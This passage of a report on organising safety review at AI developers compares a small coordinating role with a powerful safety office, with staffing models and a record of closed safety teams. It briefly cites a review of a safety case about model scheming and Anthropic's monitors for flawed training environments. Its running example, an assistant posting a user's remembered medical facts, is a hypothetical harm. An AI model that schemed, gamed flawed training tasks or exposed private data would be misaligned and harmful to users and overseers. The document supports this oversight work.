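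Next, the reviewer needs to test the new model with memory and posting both switched on. The same test on the old model might well pass, because that model seldom brought up stored facts unasked.

Comparing the assumptions first also saves a lot of testing, because the review body can then test only the few combinations that matter. Twelve releases in a quarter make 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, far too many to test one by one.

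The review body gains influence because it can tell the teams something they did not know. An engineer who has just learned that her feature will publish medical facts has a reason to read the reviewers' next message. But the reviewers can only compare what the teams wrote down. If the memory team had never stated its assumption about replies, the reviewer would have had to guess it.

Any such search may miss some hazards. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) describes the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that systems with complex interactions and tight links between their parts will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. If he was right, a comparison that finds no problems cannot prove a set of releases safe, and the company still has to watch them after launch. Reviewers should still catch the hotel review, though, because they could predict it from three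 short documents.

### Laboratory drains

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes people who did this kind of comparison with almost no formal power. They worked at "Eastern University", the paper's name for an American research university with more than 500 laboratories. In 1999 inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent five days there and recorded more than 3,000 violations. The agency and the university both regarded all but one as minor. The major failure was that practices varied between laboratories, and the inspectors could not work out who was responsible for what.

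In a legal settlement, the university promised to build a system for managing environmental safety. It made scientists responsible for following the rules in their own laboratories and created the post of coordinator, usually one per department, to help them. The coordinators inspected laboratories and persuaded researchers to correct problems. They had some laboratory experience but lacked the expertise of the university's specialists in radiation, chemicals and biological hazards. Most of those specialists saw them as interlopers.

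A team of ethnographers followed the new system from 2001 to 2007. They sat in on meetings, worked in laboratories, interviewed staff and collected documents. Huising and Silbey then traced more than 30 questions about the rules, from when somebody raised them until the coordinators found an answer.

The coordinators asked specialists what scientists could pour down the sink and got contradictory answers. They also found that some scientists were pouring chemical waste down small drains because they believed equipment in the basement would purify it.

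The belief had once been true in places. One old building had treated its waste water, so the specialists had allowed scientists there to pour away more than elsewhere. Several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, and the university had connected some older buildings to them. Forty years of renovation had removed some tanks and cut some pipes. Scientists had also moved to other buildings, kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues. The specialists had known their advice depended on the building but had not told the scientists.

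A product team that relies on a filter it does not have makes the same mistake as a scientist who keeps pouring acid down the sink after moving to a building without a tank. At Eastern, no single person knew enough to notice the scientist's mistake. The coordinators identified it by combining information from scientists, specialists, building plans and a contact in the department that ran the plumbing.

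Huising and Silbey divide this work into four practices. The coordinators told one another about their problems at weekly meetings, asked anyone who might know something regardless of rank, fitted the conflicting accounts together, and agreed on a workable rule. Their rule was a sticker above the sinks that listed eleven kinds of substance that scientists could pour away. Everything else had to go into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory, and that this one would produce more waste than necessary. The coordinators accepted the extra waste to get a rule that people would follow.

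### Step 5: The review body convenes the teams

Once the reviewer has a finding, the memory, posting and model teams need to hear it together. Otherwise each can truthfully reply that its own product works as planned. Meeting also lets each team learn what the others can and cannot change. For example, the memory team could withhold all stored facts whenever the assistant is about to post, but that would also withhold the user's preferred language. The model team could train the model to be more discreet, but not before the launch. The posting team could show the user each post for approval before it goes out, with any remembered facts highlighted.

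The posting team should own the fix, because its feature makes a private remark public and it can add the approval screen in time. The memory team also has to label stored facts so that the screen can highlight them, and the model team should add the hotel review to its regular tests. One person on the posting team should be responsible for the whole fix, because such meetings are most often wasted when the work is divided up with nobody in charge.

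Teams will also stop coming if the reviewers have nothing to offer. At Eastern, scientists kept asking how much of a corridor had to be clear, so a coordinator asked a safety specialist for a number. The specialist would only judge corridors one at a time. This did not help the scientists, who knew that a city inspector had recently emptied a building until its corridors were clear enough. A department administrator said the coordinators lost face every time they could not answer a question. A reviewer who calls three teams together should bring at least one fix that might work.

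### Step 6: Each finding gets a written reply

The review body enters the finding in a hazard log, a shared record of each known hazard, its owner, its status and the reason for any decision to accept it. The owner must reply in writing, and a reply that the team is monitoring the hazard does not close the entry. The entry closes only when the owner provides evidence that the team has fixed the hazard, or states that the company accepts it, giving the reason and the name of the person who accepts it.

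The name on the reply matters most, because a manager who would let the subject drop at the end of a meeting may hesitate to sign a statement that the assistant will sometimes publish users' medical history. The reply also keeps the decision with the people who run the product. One American head of privacy told Bamberger and Mulligan that their team was "not responsible for compliance, they're responsible for enabling the compliance of the business". A written reply records that division of labour. It also helps later teams. If another team connects the assistant to users' calendars next year, its liaison can look up what went wrong with memory.

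A careless company can ruin the log. Managers may paste the same reason into every acceptance or let a junior engineer sign. A team may write "fixed" just because someone has changed the code, so the reviewer should repeat the original test before closing the entry.

The person who signs off on a hazard should have authority over every team whose product it affects. The manager of the posting team cannot accept this one alone, because the launch would break the memory team's promise to its users.

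### Step 7: Disagreements go up by a deadline

Suppose the posting team refuses, saying that an approval screen will put people off the feature and that the model team caused the problem and should solve it. The review body's only option is to take the dispute to the lowest-ranking executive with authority over all three teams, on a date everyone has known from the start, say ten working days before launch.

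The executive gets a single page with the hazard, each team's position and the reviewers' advice, and has four choices: order the approval screen, delay posting, launch it with memory switched off, or accept the hazard in writing. Accepting the hazard overrules the review body, and the feature launches. If the posting team never replies, the dispute still goes to the executive on the same date, so a team gains nothing by staying silent.

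With a fixed date for escalating a dispute, the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether to report a colleague. Without one, a reviewer who depends on the posting team's goodwill will be tempted to keep delaying the report until the product has launched. The deadline probably also settles some disputes early, since a manager may prefer to build a screen rather than explain to a superior why there isn't one.

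How well the step works depends on the executive. If she favours launching every time, teams will learn to ignore the first six steps and wait for her decision. In some companies, only the chief executive has authority over all three teams, and he or she may not have time to read even one page. Liaisons will also soon tell the review body less if it escalates every small disagreement.

### Woods's four requirements

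A reviewer who works like this has to get on well with the product teams and also be willing to report them to their superiors. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University who studies how organisations handle risk, ran into the same difficulty after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Staff of the US Congress, who were checking NASA's plans to reform its safety office, asked him how one designs a safety organisation. He admits that the question caught him off guard. His answer, which Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, sets out, was that it must be four things:

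- Independent: it challenges senior management's assumptions about risk.
- Involved: it takes part in everyday decisions, such as whether a system is ready, who may depart from a standard and what counts as an anomaly.
- Informed: it finds out how people actually do the work, which may differ from how managers imagine it.
- Informative: it uses what it learns to change how the organisation sees its risks and where it spends money on safety.

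Woods says that these requirements conflict, and independence and involvement conflict most obviously. He would make a safety organisation independent by funding it separately and having people outside the normal chain of command choose its leaders and hold them accountable. He would also involve it closely in daily work. A reviewer who attends the posting team's design meetings will hear about its assumptions early, but after two months she may have helped to design the feature and be reluctant to call it unsafe. If she stays away, she remains independent but knows only what the team writes down.

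German law requires data protection officers to be independent, and Bamberger and Mulligan found firms struggling with the same problem. Most of the officers they spoke to still placed staff in business units, but a few thought independence required a central office with a purely advisory role. At the extreme, one multinational had outsourced its German officer. A privacy head elsewhere in the company learned of this only when trying to contact the previous officer, and did not know the new one's name. The new officer was independent but cannot have known much about the company's products.

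Woods describes what happens when a safety organisation gets this wrong as "cold water and an empty gun". The organisation raises doubts that slow the work down, but has nothing to offer when managers ask for help, and over time they stop inviting it. He recommends giving the safety organisation substantial resources of its own and letting it decide how to spend them.

By that standard, a review body limited to the seven steps is rather weak. The liaisons keep it informed, the comparison makes it informative and the meetings keep it involved. But its independence depends on who pays for it, and it has no engineers to lend to the posting team. A small budget for building fixes would help. If the reviewers could lend the posting team an engineer for two weeks, the teams might resolve the argument over the approval screen without involving an executive.

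Woods, however, does not think safety needs a single commander. He compares it to a fishery or a water supply, which many people use and any of them can deplete. Similarly, each of the three product teams uses up a little of the margin that protects users' privacy, and none of them sees how much is left. The political economist Elinor Ostrom reviewed how people manage shared resources and found that, contrary to the usual advice to put one authority in charge, command from above works poorly, while several overlapping authorities can do well if they communicate and trust one another.

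The comparison supports coordination, but it is only an analogy, and Woods offers it tentatively. Fishermen who overfish lose their own living, whereas the posting team may lose nothing when the assistant publishes a secret that the memory team promised to keep. The users Ostrom studied had a reason to protect what they shared. A company may have to give its teams one, for example by counting accepted hazards in managers' performance reviews.

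### What made persuasion work

The coordinators at Eastern University succeeded. In the seventh year after the settlement, the EPA reinspected the university, declared it compliant and released it from the agreement. Huising and Silbey name three conditions they think such work needs, but they do not claim these are enough.

Coordinators who can only persuade need three conditions to succeed. First, people must expect outside inspections. In this case, everyone knew that the EPA would return. Second, the coordinators need free time. Their job description scheduled only a yearly meeting, inspections twice a year and a monthly meeting with the central safety office. Without that free time, they could not have traced the plumbing. Third, their superiors have to leave them alone. Nobody told the coordinators to stay within their own departments, and they argued freely with the head of the safety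 office.

A single university cannot show that all three conditions are necessary, and Huising and Silbey chose one whose leaders were unusually committed to environmental safety. They report compliance with rules rather than fewer accidents, and Eastern had no record of toxic spills or leaks before the inspection. But evidence from privacy offices supports their account of outside pressure. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at building privacy into their designs. The American privacy heads told Bamberger and Mulligan that their influence had grown as the Federal Trade Commission became more active and as state laws forced companies to disclose data breaches. In each of these settings, some outside compulsion backed the people who worked by persuasion inside the organisation.

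The studies differ more on rank. The successful privacy heads in Bamberger and Mulligan's study were senior, and some were among their company's top executives. Eastern's coordinators were junior, and the experts looked down on them. High rank therefore doesn't seem essential, at least when an inspection is due and the organisation's leaders want to pass it.

Eastern's managers praised the best coordinators as creative and technically strong, but did not notice that they relied on what they learned from one another at weekly meetings. The university's official safety system did not mention these meetings. A few coordinators never took part, and some of them left within months. An AI developer could easily copy the job titles and forms but cancel the weekly meetings to save time.

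## Why keep the role small, and why make the office powerful?

To catch the hotel review before launch, a developer could appoint two people to run the seven steps or build a department with the power to hold back the posting feature. Supporters of a small coordinating role think a review body learns more, and the builders stay more responsible, when it cannot give orders. Supporters of a powerful central safety office reply that knowing about a hazard achieves little if the product team can ignore the warning.

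### The case for a small role

Teams may talk more freely to people who cannot punish them. Suppose an engineer on the posting team notices, a week before launch, that the assistant has mentioned a clinic in a draft review. She may get help with a fix if she tells a reviewer who can only advise, but telling an office that can stop the launch may also make her team miss its launch date.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models the same choice for a chief executive facing a board of directors. The executive likes advice but dislikes interference. The board advises and interferes more effectively when it knows more about the firm, and it depends on the executive for much of that knowledge. Telling the board about a project therefore brings better advice but also a greater risk that the board will impose a different project. A more independent board interferes more, and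 beyond some point the executive stops sharing information with it. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier, less independent board.

A company might instead try to punish people for staying silent. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this would work for boards, because directors may not know what information they need, and an executive who says nothing may have nothing to report. Similarly, a safety office cannot easily tell whether an engineer on the posting team hid the clinic or never saw it.

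In the model, the executive values the advice, but a product team with good engineers may not. A coordinator can also harm the team's interests by escalating concerns. If engineers mainly fear blame, the company can deal with that directly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside team's account of reviewing one of Google DeepMind's safety arguments, recommends a no-blame culture in which people accept challenge as healthy. But such a culture protects an engineer's career, not her team's launch date. The claim about candour is therefore most plausible for hazards that would take a lot of time or money to fix, which are often the ones a reviewer most needs to hear about.

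Supporters of the small role also argue that it keeps builders responsible for safety. In *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, Mikes (2014) followed the risk officers of a Canadian power utility and a family-owned toymaker, who each had about two staff and little formal authority. The toymaker's officer refused even to correct managers when they discussed their risks: "If I started to advise or correct them, I would start owning the stuff".

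The drawback of this restraint is that builders can be poor judges of their own work. Mikes herself later wrote with Kaplan, in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* (2016), that managers have severe biases about risk and that overcoming them takes "intrusive" dialogue. Local ownership can also make accountability for risk inconsistent. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) found this at a multinational whose units interpreted central guidance for themselves.

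A small role can challenge managers without taking over their decisions, however. The toymaker's officer had a section of the board report for his own opinions, and once used it to warn that the firm might miss its target of 11% sales growth. The chief financial officer disagreed but allowed the warning to go to the board. (He could presumably have refused.)

The last argument for a modest role is that it costs little and provokes less resistance. Four consulting firms had already tried to set up company-wide risk management at the utility, each for a quarter of a million dollars by the risk officer's account, and nothing came of it. His own small team then planned twelve risk workshops a year, and demand was so high that one year it ran sixty. Both companies later moved the risk role further from the chief executive, and Mikes found its influence unchanged. The utility's second risk officer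 preferred the chief executive to ask managers how their plans could go wrong and then suggest that the risk officer could help, rather than order them to see him.

An AI developer should be careful about copying this. The utility ranked engineers' spending proposals by how much risk each would remove per dollar, so an engineer who reported a serious risk might get money to fix it, whereas a product team that reports a hazard before a launch usually gets more work. The risk officers also drew some of their power from the board. When one of the toymaker's managers was late with an update, the officer pointed out that the board would take the gap as a sign that he had lost control of the risk, and he spent three hours of his Christmas holiday filling in the forms.

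A developer could imitate both features by funding fixes for the hazards that teams report and by letting the reviewers write to the board. The role would still be small, but somewhat more expensive and less humble. Mikes's two cases cannot show that this arrangement would make products safer, because she studied officers whose success had struck her and did not measure whether their companies had fewer accidents or losses.

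### The case for a powerful office

Supporters of a central safety office first point to deadline pressure. A practitioner quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* describes the usual incentive: "We're rewarded for shipping the model". Reviewers who can only advise have to compete with that reward. Mayer (2024) and Stanford HAI, a university research institute, both describe AI ethics staff who struggle to influence product teams because they lack authority.

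In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Kerin asked the safety consultant Andrew Hopkins how companies can assess risks properly when staff are under pressure. Hopkins said that someone in the company usually understands that a plan is too risky but answers to a fairly junior business manager, so senior managers never hear the warning. He would put such specialists in a separate function whose head answers to the chief executive. They would still work inside business units, but other specialists would judge their performance, and they would receive no bonuses for production, profit or cutting costs. According to Hopkins, bp adopted this design after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and its process safety improved significantly, though he gives no figures.

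A product team can launch against advice without anyone deciding that the advice was wrong, whereas a veto holds until someone senior overrules it. A chief executive who wants the posting feature out this month may overrule a veto as readily as he would ignore advice. Some executives will do so every time, but others will hesitate, especially if they have to explain themselves later. This is probably why SE-ML's *Establish Organizational Structures for Responsible AI Governance*, a guide to good practice in machine learning, recommends giving review committees "genuine authority to delay or block deployments".

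Authority may also be the only way to get information and time. Before the 2005 explosion at bp's refinery in Texas City, the company's central safety function wrote standards for its sites but did not help check whether the sites met them, according to Engineers Ireland, a professional body. A safety office with authority could have inspected the refinery. At an AI developer, such an office could read the posting team's test logs, run the model itself and keep the gate closed until it had finished, so it would depend less on the team's candour. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) presents a theory similar to Adams and Ferreira's, in which directors can learn from detailed business data as well as from talking to the chief executive.

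Even so, the office has to know where to look, because access to every test log won't reveal a worry that an engineer has never written down. Authority more reliably gives reviewers time. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case expect AI developers to want a quick review because of commercial pressure, and a reviewer whose approval is required before a project can proceed can refuse to be hurried.

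Another reason for a large office is that safety reviews need several kinds of specialist. The six people who reviewed the DeepMind safety case between them knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing. They expect most successful review teams to need a similar mix. Two coordinators could not cover all of those fields.

This supports a large body more than a powerful one, and coordinators could borrow experts from the product teams, with some loss of independence. Supporters of the office might reply that good specialists will not stay where managers ignore them. If so, a developer would need to give specialists power to keep them, but this claim about staffing needs its own evidence.

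Finally, a visible office should be harder to bypass, because outsiders can't notice a missed review if they don't know which body should have done it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' published safety rules, gave Google DeepMind 0% for having a central risk function because its framework did not mention one. The framework assigned reviews to an "appropriate governance function". DeepMind may well have a capable body reviewing its models, but outsiders can't identify it from that description.

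Even a prominent office is vulnerable to the people above it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which proposes a board to oversee AI systems used inside a company, warns that others may be able to overrule or disband such a board, and cites the fate of OpenAI's previous directors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, says that senior managers can also capture internal audit. A prominent office may even encourage risk-taking. Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, suggests that appointing chief risk officers had this effect at banks. Still, a company will probably have to explain closing a well-known office, whereas a two-person role can lapse when one person changes jobs.

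### What an expert panel thought

In *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, 12 experts give their views on a version of this dispute. RAI stands for responsible AI, a broader subject than safety. The article is undated but probably from around mid-2023, because the magazine's *IT Governance & Leadership* page lists what seems to be the same article next to a report released that June.

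The panel considered the statement that "the management of RAI should be centralized in a specific function", rather than spread across functions and business units. Half agreed or strongly agreed. In their written answers, however, 11 of the 12 favoured a mixture in which a central team sets standards and answers for the whole effort, and business units carry out the work. One panellist who strongly agreed also wrote that each function should be responsible for putting the rules into practice. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership, who strongly disagreed, objected that sending every project through the same checks is a disadvantage when a project is complex.

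The panel's answers are opinions, and several came from people who run responsible AI programmes and are likely to see their value. The statement was also about where management should sit, not how much power it should have. A coordinating role and a central safety office are both central, so the answers support having some central body but do not favour either design.

The article comes closer to addressing the dispute in its recommendations, where it warns that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but no authority. It also warns that a team responsible for every use of AI will become a bottleneck, while one with a narrow remit will miss risks elsewhere in the company.

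### A simple calculation

The arguments for the two designs concern different steps between a product team noticing a hazard and the company dealing with it. The team has to disclose the hazard, someone has to analyse it soundly, and the company has to act on the finding. If each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, then:

chance that the hazard is dealt with = disclosure × sound analysis × action

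The figures below are invented to illustrate the dispute. In this example, teams disclose more to the small role, the office gets more action taken, and both analyse hazards equally well.

| Design | Disclosure | Sound analysis | Action | Hazard dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small role | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Powerful office | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

On these figures the office does better than the small role, even though teams hide half of what they know from it. With analysis at 0.7 and action at 0.9, the office deals with 0.63 of the hazards it hears about. If disclosure fell to 0.40, the office would only match the small role's 0.252 (before rounding), and below that the small role would do better.

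The small role would also match the office if the company acted on half of the role's sound findings instead of 40%. A fixed deadline for escalation might achieve that. Because a change of 0.1 in either figure would erase the office's lead, guessed figures are not a reliable basis for choosing between the designs.

A company with a small role also has a better chance of discovering how badly its safety review is working. Out of 100 hazards that product teams know about, someone in the small role hears of 90, analyses 63 soundly and sees the company deal with about 25. The other 38 sound findings stay in the hazard log, where a director or an auditor could find them. The office's staff never hear of 50 of the 100 hazards, and nobody can count those from the office's records.

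The calculation leaves out several things that could reverse the result. It treats the three factors as independent, but they probably affect one another. Engineers who see the company ignore a reviewer's advice may stop reporting hazards, and if disclosure to the small role fell from 0.9 to 0.6, its score would drop to 0.17. Teams may also tell the office about problems that are easy to fix and hide the harder ones, so its excellent record of action would cover mostly the least important hazards.

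The formula also leaves out delay. A hazard the company fixes six months after launch counts the same as one it fixes the day before launch, and the formula has no penalty for holding back a harmless release while reviewers work through a queue.

It also covers only hazards that some team already knows about. No team knew about the hazard behind the hotel review, so a body without the staff to compare the teams' analyses would miss it, however candid the teams were.

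Choosing between the designs therefore requires evidence about whether a developer can find and keep the people each design needs, how much product teams tell those people, how good their analysis is, and how often the company acts on it.

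## Who will staff the review body, and how long will it last?

Suppose a developer has eight product teams that each make three releases a month, which gives 24 releases to review. If a quarter of them need five days of a reviewer's time and the rest need half a day, reviews take 30 + 9 = 39 person-days a month. A reviewer might have 15 days a month for reviews after leave, meetings and upkeep of the hazard log. Three reviewers would then have 45 days between them, and reviews would fill 87% of that time.

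The figures are invented, but a developer can substitute its own. The number of reviewers depends heavily on how well the body sorts releases by risk. If all 24 releases needed five days, the developer would need eight reviewers instead of three. If the teams released twice as often, the work would rise to 78 person-days a month. Five reviewers would fall three person-days further behind every month, so the developer would need six.

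Six reviewers could keep up with the individual reviews, but perhaps not with the comparisons between products, which is how the hotel review was caught. Doubling the releases from 24 to 48 raises the number of possible pairs from 276 to 1,128, so twice the staff would have about four times as many pairs to compare.

### Why three reviewers are too few

A review body whose reviewers are busy 87% of the time may be understaffed. Product teams finish their work at irregular times, and reviewers with little slack cannot catch up after a busy week. In the simplest queue model, with one reviewer and work that arrives at random, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. That factor is 1 at 50%, 6.7 at 87% and 19 at 95%.

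The table applies a standard queueing approximation to the invented figures. The approximation assumes that releases arrive at random, that one reviewer handles each release, and that reviewers take releases in order of arrival.

| Staffing | Releases a month | Time spent on reviews | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers who can take any release | 24 | 87% | 3.8 usable days |
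| Four reviewers who can take any release | 24 | 65% | 0.5 usable days |
| Six reviewers who can take any release | 48 | 87% | 1.6 usable days |
| Three specialists who each take a third of the releases | 24 | 87% | 12.9 usable days |

With three reviewers, a team waits a little over a calendar week for a review that may take half a day. A fourth reviewer almost removes the wait. Six reviewers also clear work faster than three who are equally busy, but only if they can stand in for one another. When only one person can review biological risks and only one can review cyberattacks, a release may wait for weeks while another reviewer has nothing to do.

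Real queues can be shorter than these, because teams announce releases in advance and the review body can schedule time for them. They can also be longer, because teams often aim for the same date, such as the end of a quarter.

A resignation disrupts reviews more than a busy month does. The two remaining reviewers can do 30 of the 39 days of work that arrive each month, so the backlog grows by nine days each month. If the developer takes four months to hire a replacement, the backlog reaches 36 days. The team of three then has six spare days a month, so it needs another six months to clear the backlog.

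Reviewers under this pressure can also clear the queue by reviewing less thoroughly. If they treat two of the six long reviews as short ones, they save nine days a month, and the records will still show 24 completed reviews.

Anthropic's checks on reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, came under similar strain in the spring of 2026. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and people decided how to handle them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them and filter or fix their flaws. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't attribute those mistakes to workload, and checking a training task differs from reviewing a product.

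In April it responded by freezing changes to its training environments for about a month, which stopped the flow of new work while staff rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and restored them only after someone had fixed them. A review body that can only advise can't impose a freeze, but it can ask for more staff or ask an executive to slow the product teams down.

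### Specialists, embedded staff and engineers on rotation

A developer can hire permanent safety specialists, place reviewers inside product teams, or borrow engineers for a few months at a time. The table lists what each arrangement is likely to offer, based mostly on reasoning about how companies promote people, because none of the evidence below compares the three directly.

| | Permanent specialists | Staff placed in product teams | Engineers on rotation |
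|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on hazards and testing, weaker on how each product works | Know one product well and see little of the others | Know how the company builds things, but are new to safety review |
| Standing | Outsiders who have to earn a hearing | Colleagues whom the team already consults | Trusted by former teammates, junior among reviewers |
| Career prospects | Few senior posts unless the body is large | Promotion within the product team | A return to product work |
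| Who sets their pay | Head of the review body | Product manager, unless the company separates the two | Usually the home team |

Pay is the biggest problem for reviewers placed in product teams, because the manager they tell to delay a launch may also decide their bonus. The developer can keep reviewers in the product team but have the head of the review body appraise them. Hopkins similarly proposes that other specialists judge the performance of safety experts in business units.

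An engineer on rotation has a subtler version of the same problem, because she will soon need a job from the people whose work she is reviewing. The developer should not let her review her home team's releases, and should ask the review body to write her appraisal for the rotation. The developer also has to count the rotation towards promotion, or ambitious engineers will avoid it and managers will send whoever they can spare.

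Rotation also reduces capacity. If engineers stay for six months and spend the first one learning the work, three of them supply an average of 37.5 usable days a month, which is less than the 39 the reviews require. Three permanent specialists and one rotating engineer would supply 57.5 days and spend 68% of them on reviews. This looks like the best use of four posts for the developer in this example. The specialists would remember why the company accepted a hazard last year, and the engineer would know which parts of a team's analysis her former colleagues would write without thinking.

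### The personal cost of raising concerns

Reviewers without authority have to rely on goodwill, and some damage their careers as a result. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the best-known account of this, draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars.

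Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers and often agreed with them, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if doing so would interfere with a launch. Product teams also tended to ask for advice after they had trained a model, when there was little time left to change it. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them during product design.

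Company targets made ethics workers' position worse. Managers judged product staff on measures such as revenue and monthly users, so a reviewer who wanted to slow a product down had to prove that the delay would save money. One intern's job was to find evidence that a company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by restricting it, but he saw no one find any while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising, and each reorganisation could cut ethics workers off from the contacts they depended on.

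Dave, a pseudonymous interviewee, started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch and had to become a whistleblower without protection. He said people in his position were often too junior to make such decisions. Other interviewees thought women and people of colour faced a greater risk when they spoke up, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

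These interviews mainly record what ethics workers feared, and Ali and colleagues did not count lost promotions or dismissals. They approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore be missing the most frightened people, or people who had no complaint and saw no reason to talk. The study also predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for releasing dangerous models, and it deals largely with fairness. At least one of its findings still seems current, though. Some OpenAI employees see the company's repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

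A fixed date for escalation would have spared Dave some of that pressure, and a few interviewees worked at companies with something similar. Their product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a "sensitive use" went to a committee for approval. Most of these interviewees liked the arrangement.

Even friendly product teams may not know that the reviewers exist. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and six replied. Only one of the six had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Critics had repeatedly accused another company of racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products," he said.

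### How risk managers gained influence at two banks

The accounting researchers Hall, Mikes and Millo spent five years following risk managers at two British banks, known by the pseudonyms "Saxon" and "Anglo" (*How do risk managers become influential?*, 2014). On paper, the two groups had the same influence. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) explains that, in practice, Saxon's risk managers worked on important decisions throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialities.

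Saxon's risk managers did four things well, and Anglo's did only some of them well. Saxon's risk managers looked for new problems they could help with, built tools such as quarterly risk reports, drew on business managers' knowledge when designing the tools, and made sure that everyone could understand the results. The tools mattered because a risk manager cannot attend every meeting, but a report that managers use can influence the discussion when she is absent.

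*Do they look to you?* (2013), a blog post about the research, describes how Saxon's risk managers won support for their scenario-planning templates. They gave early versions to divisional managers, who could discuss them with their senior staff. A safety review body could do the same with its own template. But Saxon's risk managers kept control of the final design, and a review body should too, or the product teams may remove whichever questions cause them trouble.

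A related study by researchers at Harvard and the London School of Economics, described in CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists*, traces one risk manager's rise at an unnamed British bank. She distributed 10,000 booklets on risk across the bank and introduced an early warning system. Senior managers began to use her tools in quarterly reviews of division heads' performance. The researchers thought her tools had to serve top executives' goals, and that she had to interpret the results in person.

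A comparison of two banks cannot show that these skills give risk managers influence. Saxon's executives may have wanted to hear about risk anyway, which would have made its risk managers look skilful. Influence is also a poor substitute for reducing losses, which is what a bank or an AI developer needs from its reviewers.

The time this takes may be the biggest difficulty for an AI developer. The risk manager with the booklets built up her position over about ten years, but some AI developers' safety teams have lasted less than a year.

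### How long safety and ethics teams have lasted

Five team closures are well known from press reports and company statements. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had disbanded its Ethics and Society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles, and that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible AI team. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it had dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced its closure. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI.

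| Team | Size | Lifespan | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about seven at the end | Running by 2020, closed in March 2023 | Part of wider job cuts; other staff would continue the work |
| Meta, Responsible AI | No firm figure | 2019 to November 2023, about four years | To bring staff closer to product development |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | No firm figure | July 2023 to May 2024, ten months | To integrate the work more deeply across research |
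| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | No firm figure | Start unclear, closed in October 2024 | No separate reason; its head was leaving and members joined other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Six or seven | September 2024 to February 2026, about 16 months | Routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company |

Neither a team's prominence nor its size is a good guide to how long it will last. OpenAI launched the Superalignment team with a public promise of a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and closed it within a year. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was small and fairly obscure, but it did not last much longer. Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team from about 30 people to about seven in a reorganisation several months before closing it, so the team was small when it closed partly because the company was already winding it down.

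Five closures are too few to establish whether prominence affects a team's chance of being closed, even if all five teams were prominent. If prominent and obscure teams were equally common and equally likely to close, at least four of five closures would still involve prominent teams 19% of the time. Nobody knows how common the two kinds are. Journalists report the closure of teams their readers have heard of, and may never learn that an obscure team existed. A fair comparison would also include teams that survived, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which the company kept when it closed Ethics and Society. Microsoft said in 2024 that more than 400 people across the company worked on responsible AI.

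The five teams are also an odd sample for this purpose. None of them ran safety review across product teams or could delay a release, and three belonged to the same company.

A company may cut a function for getting in the way. Lloyds Bank, for example, announced the loss of 150 risk management jobs amid complaints that the division had acted as a "blocker", according to *Between the lines*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. The division's size and formal duties did not prevent the cuts. Still, a bank can lose 150 risk staff and keep a risk department, while an AI developer with only two review coordinators would have nobody left if it cut both.

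The three OpenAI teams also all closed around the time their leaders left or changed jobs, which may matter more than the teams' size. Superalignment ended within days of the departures of its two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left, and some of its projects went to Mission Alignment. Mission Alignment closed when its head, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and he had left the company by August 2026.

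The leaders may have left because their teams were already losing support. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Either way, a developer can make a review body less dependent on one person by appointing a deputy with the same access to executives, writing down the body's duties, and requiring the board's approval to close the body or leave its top post empty.

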